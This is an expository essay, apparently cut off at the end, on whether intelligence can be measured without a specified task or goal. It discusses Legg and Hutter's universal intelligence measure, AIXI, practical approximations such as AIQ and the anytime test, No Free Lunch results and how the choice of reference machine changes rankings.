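# Whether intelligence can be measured without a specified task or goal

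## What measuring intelligence requires

Every intelligence test gives people, animals or machines a score for how intelligent they are, and somebody has to decide in advance what counts as doing well. In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet assembled the first modern test from 30 short tasks for children, including naming parts of the body, counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. He compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. Psychologists have written many tests since, and computer scientists have added their own for machines.

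Most people don't think of intelligence as being good at any single thing. The chess computer Deep Blue played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, but Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that a change in the rules of chess would have made the machine useless until people reworked it, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. A score needs a scoring rule, and any one rule seems to measure something narrower than intelligence. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the particular task or goal from the measurement. Whether any of them works depends partly on what it means to remove a task or goal, which requires a few definitions.

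### Tasks, goals and rewards

Suppose a woman is teaching her dog to fetch a ball in the garden. The dog's *environment* is whatever receives its actions and sends something back, which here means the garden, the ball and the woman. The dog gets back observations (sights, smells, her voice) and sometimes a biscuit. The biscuit is a crude form of *reward*, which is technically a number sent to a system at each step that measures how well it is doing by some goal. A *goal* is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. The woman ranks a ball in her hand above a ball dropped at her feet, and both above a ball lost in the hedge. The dog need not share that ranking, and probably just wants the biscuit. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does after each history of observations and actions, such as running when she has just thrown the ball and lying down after three throws without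 a biscuit. A *task* is a situation together with a rule for scoring what anyone does in it. The garden becomes a task only when we add a scoring rule, such as one point for each ball returned within a minute. Giving one point for each hole dug instead would make it a different task.

Rewards matter to measurement because a tester cannot always explain the goal. Legg and Hutter note that explaining it in words works for people but achieves little with a dog or a cat, and a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions either. Their framework therefore uses reward to convey the goal. The system always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it. The drawback, familiar from research on animals, is that a low score may mean that the subject could not do the task, or only that it had not worked out what the task was.

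### Three claims in one question

Asking whether intelligence can be measured without a specified task or goal conflates three claims, and a measure can satisfy any one of them but not the other two.

Measuring intelligence without a specified task can mean combining performance over many tasks instead of singling one out. This is a *task-general measure*. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built such a measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from an established psychological model of human cognition, gave each 10% of the total, and scored OpenAI's models GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The measure still depends on goals, because the tester nearly always tells the system what to do (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback is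 an exception) and all the tasks have better and worse answers.

Another claim is that a test withholds its goal from the system. Such a *goal-withheld test* has a fixed goal, which the system must work out for itself. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation presented in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible moves. From the standard prompt, a model learns that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. In the game FT09, which *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes, the player has to discover that small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. A test consisting only of FT09 would be goal-withheld but far from task-general. It would also still have a goal, because the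 designers wrote the win condition into the program.

The most demanding claim is that the measure contains no goal or reward, whether known or unknown to the system. Empowerment is a candidate for such a *goal-free measure*. It is the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about the later states of its environment, or roughly how much difference the agent's choices make to what happens next. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, computed it for language models moving about a 5 by 5 grid described in words. An agent surrounded by immovable boxes, which could only move between two squares, scored very low, and an agent that could push the boxes aside scored much higher. The calculation uses only observations and actions, but the agents did know of a goal, because the researchers had told each one to reach a particular square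 in order to produce behaviour to study. The experiment also used only one small grid, so it did not test the measure across a wide range of tasks.

Some of these claims can be true of the same measure. ARC-AGI-3 averages over dozens of games, so it is task-general as well as goal-withheld, at least within one narrow kind of game. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is much broader. It sums a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and the system again has to find out what earns reward. Neither measure is goal-free. Doing well without instructions shows that a machine can find a goal, but it is not evidence that the machine's score would hold if the goal changed.

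### The choices behind a score

Whichever claim a tester wants to make, they still have to decide which system to score, which goals to score it by (or what to use instead), how to weight them, what baseline to compare the system with, which resources to count against it, and what unit to report.

With current AI, choosing which system to measure is not trivial. A language model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, the surrounding software that passes it the screen and carries its notes from turn to turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that, at the same reasoning effort setting, Astra scored 54.8% with a plain harness that treats every company's models alike and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra's best result with the plain harness at any setting was 62.7%. OpenAI's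 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether such a score belongs to the model alone or to the model together with its memory arrangements. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, which seems right, but it means Astra has no single score.

The tester's choice of goals is most obvious in tests of animals. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Few people would accept that, so testers choose other goals, which tend to reflect human senses and motives. Rats, for example, learn some relationships far more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a tester who relied on sight could easily underrate them.

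Changing the weights given to tests can reverse a ranking even when the systems stay the same. Suppose system A scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 on three tests, and system B scores 0.6 on each. With equal weights, B leads with 0.60, while A gets (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.47. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A leads with 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while B still gets 0.60. A leads whenever the first test carries more than half the weight. If one system did at least as well as the other on every test, no choice of weights could put it behind, but this is rarely the case when comparing a specialist with an all-rounder.

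Weighting abilities equally is itself a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under the ten equal weights of the AGI score, a system earns 9 points for scoring 90% on processing speed even if it cannot store new long-term memories, which seems a much more serious deficit than slowness. The rule for combining scores also matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can compensate for a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, so a geometric mean of its ten results would be zero instead of 57%. Even if the list of abilities comes from established psychology, the tester still has to choose the weights, the rule for combining scores and how to adapt human tests to machines, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes.

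Measuring intelligence also requires deciding how much weight to give rewards at different times. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with an agent that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps, the second leads by about 936 to 900.

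A score also needs a *baseline*, which is the distribution of outcomes expected if the system were absent or acted at random. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. Always guessing one is right half the time, which means little until it is compared with guessing 0, 1 or 2 at random, which is right a third of the time. Tests for people mostly use a comparison group instead of chance. IQ is defined as a position relative to other people, with the average set at 100. Legg and Hutter reject this approach for machines because the spread of machine performance keeps changing as technology advances. ARC Prize compares machines with members of the public who completed the same level.

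Measuring efficiency also requires choosing which resource to count, and the concept of efficiency doesn't settle that choice. An ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves. If the human reference player needs 10 moves and the machine takes 100, the machine gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level, however long it reasoned between moves. The foundation calls this an "opinionated decision" in *ARC-AGI-3*. By that standard Astra, at its highest effort and with the more generous harness, beat the human median on 96% of levels. That run cost $17,332, or about $315 a game if spread over the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $12.78 per game attempted. ARC Prize also gives a human cost of 0.067 cents a game, which prices the brain's energy as electricity and leaves out the person's time. Astra is therefore more efficient than people in moves but at least 20 times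 less efficient in dollars.

Readers notice the choice of unit least. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that because test results are numbers, people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule. People have learned to isolate length and weight in things as different as soldiers, bricks and molecules, but he did not think intelligence testers had done the same for intelligence. Without an agreed unit, there is also no settled way to convert raw performance into a score. For example, if the scores of the earlier systems A and B are weighted equally but squared before averaging, as ARC Prize squares its efficiency ratios, both systems average exactly 0.36 and B no longer leads.

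### Two starting points

One response is to define intelligence by the tests. "Intelligence is what the tests test," the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). He offered this as a narrow definition to start from until further observation allowed a wider one. As evidence that there was something to define, he noted that people who took several tests ranked in roughly the same order on each. He attributed this to a common factor, now called the g factor, running through otherwise separate abilities. He did not think anyone could test the common factor by itself. On his account, intelligence is like power in physics, which can be observed only when it drives a machine.

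The definition is hard to apply beyond humans, as Boring partly acknowledged. He wrote that an animal's success in a maze cannot count as a test of intelligence until correlations tie it to the common factor. The same caution would apply to a machine that passes a test written for people, because the correlations that justified the test came from humans and may not hold for something built differently.

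The other response is to look for what people mean by the word. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes this sentence as combining skill at particular tasks with generality, two ideas that definitions often keep separate.

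Legg and Hutter's summary is good, though perhaps less neutral than it looks. Several definitions in the collection mention no goal. The psychologist Lewis Terman's is "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and the AI researcher Roger Schank's is getting better over time. Legg and Hutter can reply that such capacities help an agent reach its goals and are therefore implicit in their sentence, but that interpretation goes beyond what the definitions have in common. The summary has not ended the argument either. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six rival families of definition, from IQ tests through reward and learning efficiency to prediction, and finds none of them widely agreed on.

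Legg and Hutter include goals in their definition of intelligence because, they argue, an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This argument is hard to dispute for an agent that does nothing, but it is weaker for an agent that acts without caring about the outcome, because a tester can still observe what that agent does and may find something other than success to measure. Legg and Hutter then had to choose which goals to include, and they included every goal that a computable environment can pose.

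## Averaging performance over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter express universal intelligence as a formula. Constructing it requires a model of how an agent and an environment interact, a score for the agent in each environment, and a way to add up infinitely many scores.

### From the interaction loop to a single number

The environment and the agent take turns forever, with the environment giving an observation and a reward and the agent responding with an action. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each possible next action after any history, and the environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The formula depends on nothing else about them, so π can describe a learning program, an algorithm that prints the digits of √e, or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

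The score V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect to collect in environment μ. Since the loop never ends, this total could be infinite. The standard solution is discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent hardly plans more than 20 steps ahead, and whatever factor the tester picks, some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition rather than one for each discount factor, so they dropped discounting and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Some of these give most of their reward early and others give it late, so whether an agent that earns quickly scores higher than one that explores first depends on how much weight each kind of environment has.

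The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine. (The reference machine is the universal computer on which we count program lengths, and changing it can change the ranking of agents.) A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself is likely to reproduce it. An environment is a kind of program too, so it has a complexity K(μ). Its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each additional bit. The universal intelligence of a policy, written with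 the Greek letter upsilon, is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ with a total reward of at most 1.

This formula includes goals even though no symbol stands for one, because the program for each environment contains a rule for giving out reward. The dog's garden with biscuits for fetching and the same garden with biscuits for digging count as two environments, and the sum includes both. Universal intelligence therefore covers every computable goal.

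Legg and Hutter concede that putting the goal inside the environment is a simplification, since the physical universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They rule out giving the agent full control of its own reward, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to people taking drugs. The goal therefore always comes from outside the agent, and an agent that ignored the reward to pursue its own project would score badly, however cleverly it pursued it.

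### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 7 bits. Policy X does very well in the simplest one and badly in the other two, while policy Y is mediocre in the simplest and very good in those two.

| Complexity | Weight | X's reward | X's weighted reward | Y's reward | Y's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.5 | 0.1250 |
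| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.0063 | 0.9 | 0.0563 |
| 7 bits | 1/128 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.9 | 0.0070 |
| Total | | | 0.232 | | 0.188 |

X has the higher weighted score because the simplest environment carries 78% of the total weight. A plain average would put Y far ahead, at 0.77 to 0.37. Perfect scores in the other two environments would raise Y's weighted score only to 0.195, still below X's. With its other scores unchanged, Y would have to improve from 0.5 to 0.675 in the simplest environment to match X.

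In the real sum, there are more environments at higher complexities, which partly makes up for their small weights. But the total weight is finite, so beyond some level of complexity, all the remaining environments together contribute very little.

Legg and Hutter expect the measure to give low scores to specialists such as Deep Blue. Chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue does nothing useful anywhere else. They rank it below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have tended to earn good rewards after each observation. This seems right, but policy X shows that a specialist in something simple can score very well.

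The order is more predictable among simple learners. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide earns a small reward for each step it rests. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next step earns much more than two steps of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs, while one that adds up the next two rewards will keep climbing. The second agent can also exploit most of what the first one can, so it should generally have the higher Υ.

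### Should simple environments count for more?

Because there are infinitely many environments, the weights have to shrink eventually. Legg and Hutter make them shrink with complexity because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Their example is a number series like those in IQ tests. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule 2k, which makes the next number 10, but they also fit 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which makes it 58. Testers mark 10 as correct, so they already treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence. Many hypotheses likewise fit what an agent has seen in an unfamiliar environment, and the weights ensure that agents who favour simple ones do better on average.

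More intelligent agents do not do better every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note, and by the 13th round any sensible person is saying yes every time. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the 13th round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but we wouldn't call that intelligent.

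This is a good argument for an agent to bet on simplicity, but a weaker one for a tester to give simple environments more weight, because the tester doesn't have to guess which environment is running. Legg and Hutter could reply that a score should predict how the agent will do in environments nobody has picked yet, and that simple ones are more likely to come up. That may be true, but it is a claim about the world rather than part of the concept of intelligence.

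In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) criticize the weighting for concentrating on very simple environments. They calculate that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen". Many of the simplest environments are also useless for telling agents apart, such as one that always returns the same observation and reward. An agent that excelled in complex environments but was not very good in simple ones would get a low score.

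High complexity does not guarantee difficulty either. Legg and Hutter describe a very intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is an optimal policy. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of an environment with an elaborate region that the agent can reach only through one sequence of n actions. If each step offers two actions, an agent acting at random has one chance in 2^n of ever seeing that region, and the environment is simple in practice for most agents.

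The weights don't have to halve with each additional bit of complexity, even though there are infinitely many environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point to schemes in which the weights fall very slowly, or stay equal up to a complexity threshold and then fall. Another option is to leave out environments below a certain complexity, but nobody has a principled way to choose the cutoff, and a test without simple environments would be useless for weak subjects. Halving the weights is a choice with an elegant mathematical theory behind it, and it has a large effect on which subject ranks first.

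### AIXI and the limits of computation

Universal intelligence grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on this measure. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment μ a prior probability based on the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities in favour of the environments that fit its history. It then considers every possible course of events and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward.

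No policy can have a higher Υ than AIXI, because AIXI maximises the weighted average that Υ measures. Legg and Hutter say that they derived the measure from an ordering of agents which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the measure. Better evidence is the proof that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent could achieve this. No general agent can do so in some environments, because one early mistake is permanent and the agent has seen nothing that would help it avoid that mistake.

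Nobody can compute Υ or build AIXI. To find the shortest program that produces an object, we would have to know what all the shorter programs produce. Some of these never stop running, and no procedure can always identify which ones. No general method can therefore calculate the weights that both Υ and AIXI depend on. Even if we knew the complexities, working out AIXI's expectations over all possible futures would still take far too much computation to be feasible.

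Legg and Hutter do not think this counts against a definition. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a limited set of tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. The same argument would apply to Boring's proposal that intelligence is what the tests test. This is a fair defence of having an ideal, but an ideal that nobody can compute is useful only if some tests come reasonably close to it.

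### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

The most direct approximation is the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which Legg and Veness (2011) introduced in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated the program for each environment at random, bit by bit, until it reached its end. Each extra bit halves the probability of generating a particular program, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. The tester can then simply average the agent's results, without calculating Kolmogorov complexity.

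Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, and added a ninth that produces a random symbol. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, along with programs that lacked an instruction to read the agent's actions or to write an output. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, and they ran every program both ways. This paired each goal in the test with its opposite, so an agent acting at random would average zero. The agent might not be able to tell from its observations alone which version it was in, so it had to find out from the reward.

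The simplest agent that Legg and Veness tested acted at random. Another tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked as the two researchers had expected, with MC-AIXI first and the random agent last with a score of zero. Shorter runs lowered the scores, and MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, lost its lead. MC-AIXI's AIQ consistently rose when it did more planning.

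The test also put less weight on trivial environments than one might expect from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's 95% figure. Almost 40% of the programs that survived the filters were no more than ten symbols long, but a significant share had 20 symbols or more. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, Legg and Veness could not understand many of the environments they inspected.

These results are encouraging, but the comparison was easy. Most of the agents were more elaborate versions of the ones ranked below them, so hardly anyone would have disputed the expected order. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct, and that they had tried only one reference machine with minor variations. The change in MC-AIXI's position also shows that the length of the run, which the tester chooses, can affect the ranking.

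### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for subjects of any ability and speed, and give a usable score whenever the tester stopped it. Their *anytime test* starts by giving the subject one microsecond in an environment of the lowest complexity. Each new environment then lasts 50% longer than the one before. A positive average reward raises the complexity of the next environment and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the size of the reward. Because the change is proportional, a subject can't get back to easy environments by failing very slightly on purpose. The final score is the average over all the environments.

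At this rate the time limit takes about 35 environments to grow from a microsecond to a second. A person would score zero in most of those, and the zeros would count towards their average, though they would affect it less the longer the test continued. Legg and Hutter leave speed of computation out of their definition because, they argue, we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think that ignoring time would make intelligence look too easy to build, since an exhaustive search might then count as intelligent. They also describe a version that counts steps instead of seconds, and suggest giving both so that testers can distinguish a slow subject from an unintelligent one.

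To make the test feasible, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version that penalises slow environments. They also let rewards range from −1 to 1 and removed Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward, under which an environment would typically give out most of its reward early and favour hasty agents. Every environment has to be balanced, meaning that random actions earn zero on average, and the agent must always be able to affect its future rewards. Many board games fail this last condition. In draughts (checkers), for example, a player can reach a position where every move loses. They therefore changed the scoring so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25.

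That fix is sensible, but it changes the goal, because a player who wants to win has no reason to care how long a lost game lasts. Legg and Hutter could claim to have chosen no particular goals because they included all the computable ones, but anyone who designs a usable test has to select some and adjust others. The 2010 paper illustrates how different subjects ought to score but reports no measurements, so it could not show whether the selection was good.

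### People against a simple learning program

The first measurements appeared in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), in which Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. The test had seven environments, each with three to nine cells that the subject could move among. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in a repeating pattern, with Good leaving positive rewards and Evil leaving negative ones. The subject could see both characters but had to work out which was which. A whole test lasted 350 steps, or about 20 minutes for a person.

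The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, on a scale where random behaviour averages zero. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few people to show that the two performed equally well. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that people's true average could be anywhere from about 0.05 above Q-learning's to 0.09 below it. Both did worse on more complex patterns, though the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

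Insa-Cabrera and colleagues write that they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, even though it scored about as well as people, and they infer that the test was probably not general enough. Some of the conditions favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on environments of this type and used the best. Good and Evil never reacted to anything the subject did, so the subject did not need to anticipate another agent. On the other hand, people could carry lessons from one environment to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had the kind of simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people.

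All of this may be right, but Legg and Hutter had already considered another possibility. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wondered whether people might have less universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. If so, a good approximation to Υ should produce roughly this near tie, and the mistake would be to treat Υ as a measure of what we ordinarily mean by intelligence. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the test was so much narrower than the formula. It does show that researchers judge a universal test partly by whether its results match their expectations, which is why they accepted AIQ's ranking of algorithms but distrusted this result.

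Earlier work had shown that a relatively simple program could get respectable scores on ordinary IQ tests. From this, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues draw the more general lesson that a test can work well for comparing people with people, or machines with machines, and still fail to put both on the same scale.

### One test for every kind of subject

The attempt to measure all subjects on one scale is often called *universal psychometrics*. Its supporters have good reasons to be dissatisfied with the alternatives. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) argue in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that specific tasks such as chess or the quiz show Jeopardy!, though popular milestones for AI, are unsuitable for evaluating a machine's intelligence. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012) that every psychological test in practical use either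 lacks a mathematical foundation or does not work for all kinds of subject, which for them include animals, machines and collectives.

A fair test can use the same environments for everyone, but its interface has to suit each subject. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could no longer speak. His slow and limited means of responding would have held him back severely on a conventional intelligence test, but nobody should have concluded that he lacked intelligence. In the comparison with Q-learning, people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and the designers avoided marking Evil with a skull and crossbones because this would have given the answer away. The program faced the same underlying problem, but somebody still had to judge what made the two versions equally hard.

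The reward is harder to translate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest that an ape could receive no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a middling reward and two for a high reward, but this works only while the ape wants more fruit. An ape that had eaten enough might understand the environment perfectly but stop trying, and its score would fall even though it was no less intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem in theory by assuming that the agent always tries to maximise its reward. But a tester has to find something that each subject will reliably work for, and a subject that wants nothing the tester can offer will get a low score however intelligent it is.

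## How the weighting of goals decides the ranking

A tester who found a suitable reward for every subject would still have to decide how much weight to give each environment. Equal weights are impossible across the infinite set of computable environments. They are possible across a finite set, but if that set is broad enough, every system gets the same score.

### Counting every problem equally

Suppose a program has seen the bits 0101 and has to predict the next two, one at a time. The table shows how many bits each of three simple strategies gets right for the four possible continuations.

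| Next two bits | Expect alternation | Expect a repeat of the last bit | Always say 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 01 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all four continuations of the next two bits are equally likely, every predictor is right half the time on average, because whatever has happened so far, the next bit is 0 in half of the remaining continuations and 1 in the other half. Most people would expect the bits to keep alternating, and they would get both right if the pattern continued, but averaged over all four continuations this strategy does no better than any other.

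*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a similar result for search algorithms, which look for a good option, such as a short delivery route, and learn how good each option is only by trying it. The theorem assumes finitely many options and finitely many possible values. A problem is any assignment of values to options, and each algorithm's performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. Repeated tries of the same option don't count as new trials, and performance depends only on the values found, not on computing time. Under these assumptions, any two algorithms have the same average performance after the same number of trials, however the tester turns the values into a score. An algorithm that looks for the top of a hill by walking downhill does as well on average as one that walks uphill, and both do as well as choosing at random.

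*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) summarises a version of this result for programs that learn from labelled examples. No classifier beats random guessing on cases outside its training data when performance is averaged over all possible distributions.

The equal weights matter a great deal. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper theorem, under which all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. Most practical sets probably fail this condition. For example, neighbouring points on a map of real hills usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would remove that similarity. The theorem also mostly fails when the options form a continuous line, according to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014).

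Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he and Macready used the uniform average as a mathematical tool and were not advocating it. The theorem should therefore not be read as a description of the world. But he also warns that pointing out that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not justify any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well when it suits the distribution of problems it is used on, so anyone defending one has to assume something about that distribution, for example by preferring simple hypotheses.

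Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, extended the result to agents that collect rewards. He considered environments that have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one, and he gave equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards. To see why, suppose the only rewards are 0 and 1. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, another gives 0 and is otherwise identical. The agent cannot have been in that state before, so it arrives there in the same way in both environments, and the two rewards average one half. Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states by arguing that the physical universe obeys it, because some irreversible process is always happening somewhere.

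### Changing the reference machine

If equal weights produce no ranking, any ranking from averaging over all these problems must come from unequal weights. (*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up the scores at all assumes the environments are comparable, an assumption that pluralists about intelligence reject.) In universal intelligence, the weights come from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. A game that takes thousands of bits to describe in one programming language might take only a few in a language that has a built-in command for it.

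Policies X and Y from the previous section illustrate the effect of changing the machine. On the original machine, their three environments had complexities of 2, 4 and 7 bits. Suppose that on another machine the complexities are 7, 4 and 2 bits.

| Environment | X's reward | Y's reward | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/128 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
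| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/128 | 1/4 |

Although neither policy's behaviour has changed, X's score falls from 0.232 to about 0.038, while Y's rises from 0.188 to about 0.285. X used to lead by about a quarter, but Y now scores more than seven times as much.

Hibbard proved that a reference machine can favour any one environment the tester chooses. His machine runs the chosen environment when it receives the one-bit program "1", and accepts ordinary programs only after a long string of zeros. The chosen environment has a weight of one half. If the string has at least eleven zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than a thousandth. An agent's score is therefore almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment. If that environment were a game of chess, Deep Blue would score close to the top of the universal intelligence scale.

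Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, so no policy's lead over another is safe from such reversals. Whenever two policies would act differently in a situation that both can reach, there is an environment that leads them there and then gives full reward forever for the first policy's action and nothing for the second's, and another environment that does the opposite. So for any two such policies, some weights put the first ahead and others put the second ahead.

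### Bad universal priors

The rest of the paper is about how far the scores can move. Hutter devised universal intelligence with Legg, and he and Leike describe the paper's results as "entirely negative". They use a slightly different version of the measure, with discounted rewards and a somewhat larger class of environments, but the weights play the same role.

AIXI is the agent that scores highest on a given reference machine. Whatever its first action is, we can construct an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with that action and always gives the maximum reward to an agent that starts differently. Another reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, the same AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, while every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

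Leike and Hutter also proved that the weights can be chosen so that any given computable policy, even doing nothing, scores as close as we like to the maximum. To favor doing nothing, the heavily weighted environment behaves normally until the agent acts, then cuts off all reward forever.

The same weights can make AIXI perform badly if it uses them as its initial beliefs about the world. It believes that acting would probably be disastrous, so it does nothing as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from doing nothing. Because it doesn't act, it never discovers that this belief is wrong. Leike and Hutter call such a set of weights a *dogmatic prior*. By choosing a prior that locks in a bad enough policy, they can make AIXI score close to the lowest possible on the original machine.

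If only a fixed number of steps count toward the score, some reference machine gives every policy the same score. Suppose the agent has two possible actions at each of 100 steps, and every program on this machine begins with 100 bits that determine which of the agent's actions to swap for the alternative. All 2^100 patterns of swaps are equally long, so they have the same weight, and each action is as likely to have the other action's effect as its own. The agent's choices therefore don't affect its expected reward. This is the same tie that equal weights produced, which Υ was meant to avoid.

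Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is entirely subjective, and that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence. They proved that the formula gives no ranking until someone chooses the machine, but not that reasonable choices would lead to very different rankings. Each machine in their proofs is built to favor or penalize a particular policy, or to make all policies tie, and they say we should consider such machines unnatural. A good learning algorithm might still rank above a random one under every ordinary programming language. Legg and Veness tried only minor variations of one language, so their results are weak evidence either way.

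### Why the invariance theorem does not help

Changing the universal machine changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every object by at most a constant, a result called the *invariance theorem*. This holds because any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, and the constant is roughly the length of that program. A change of that size seems harmless when complexities run to millions of bits.

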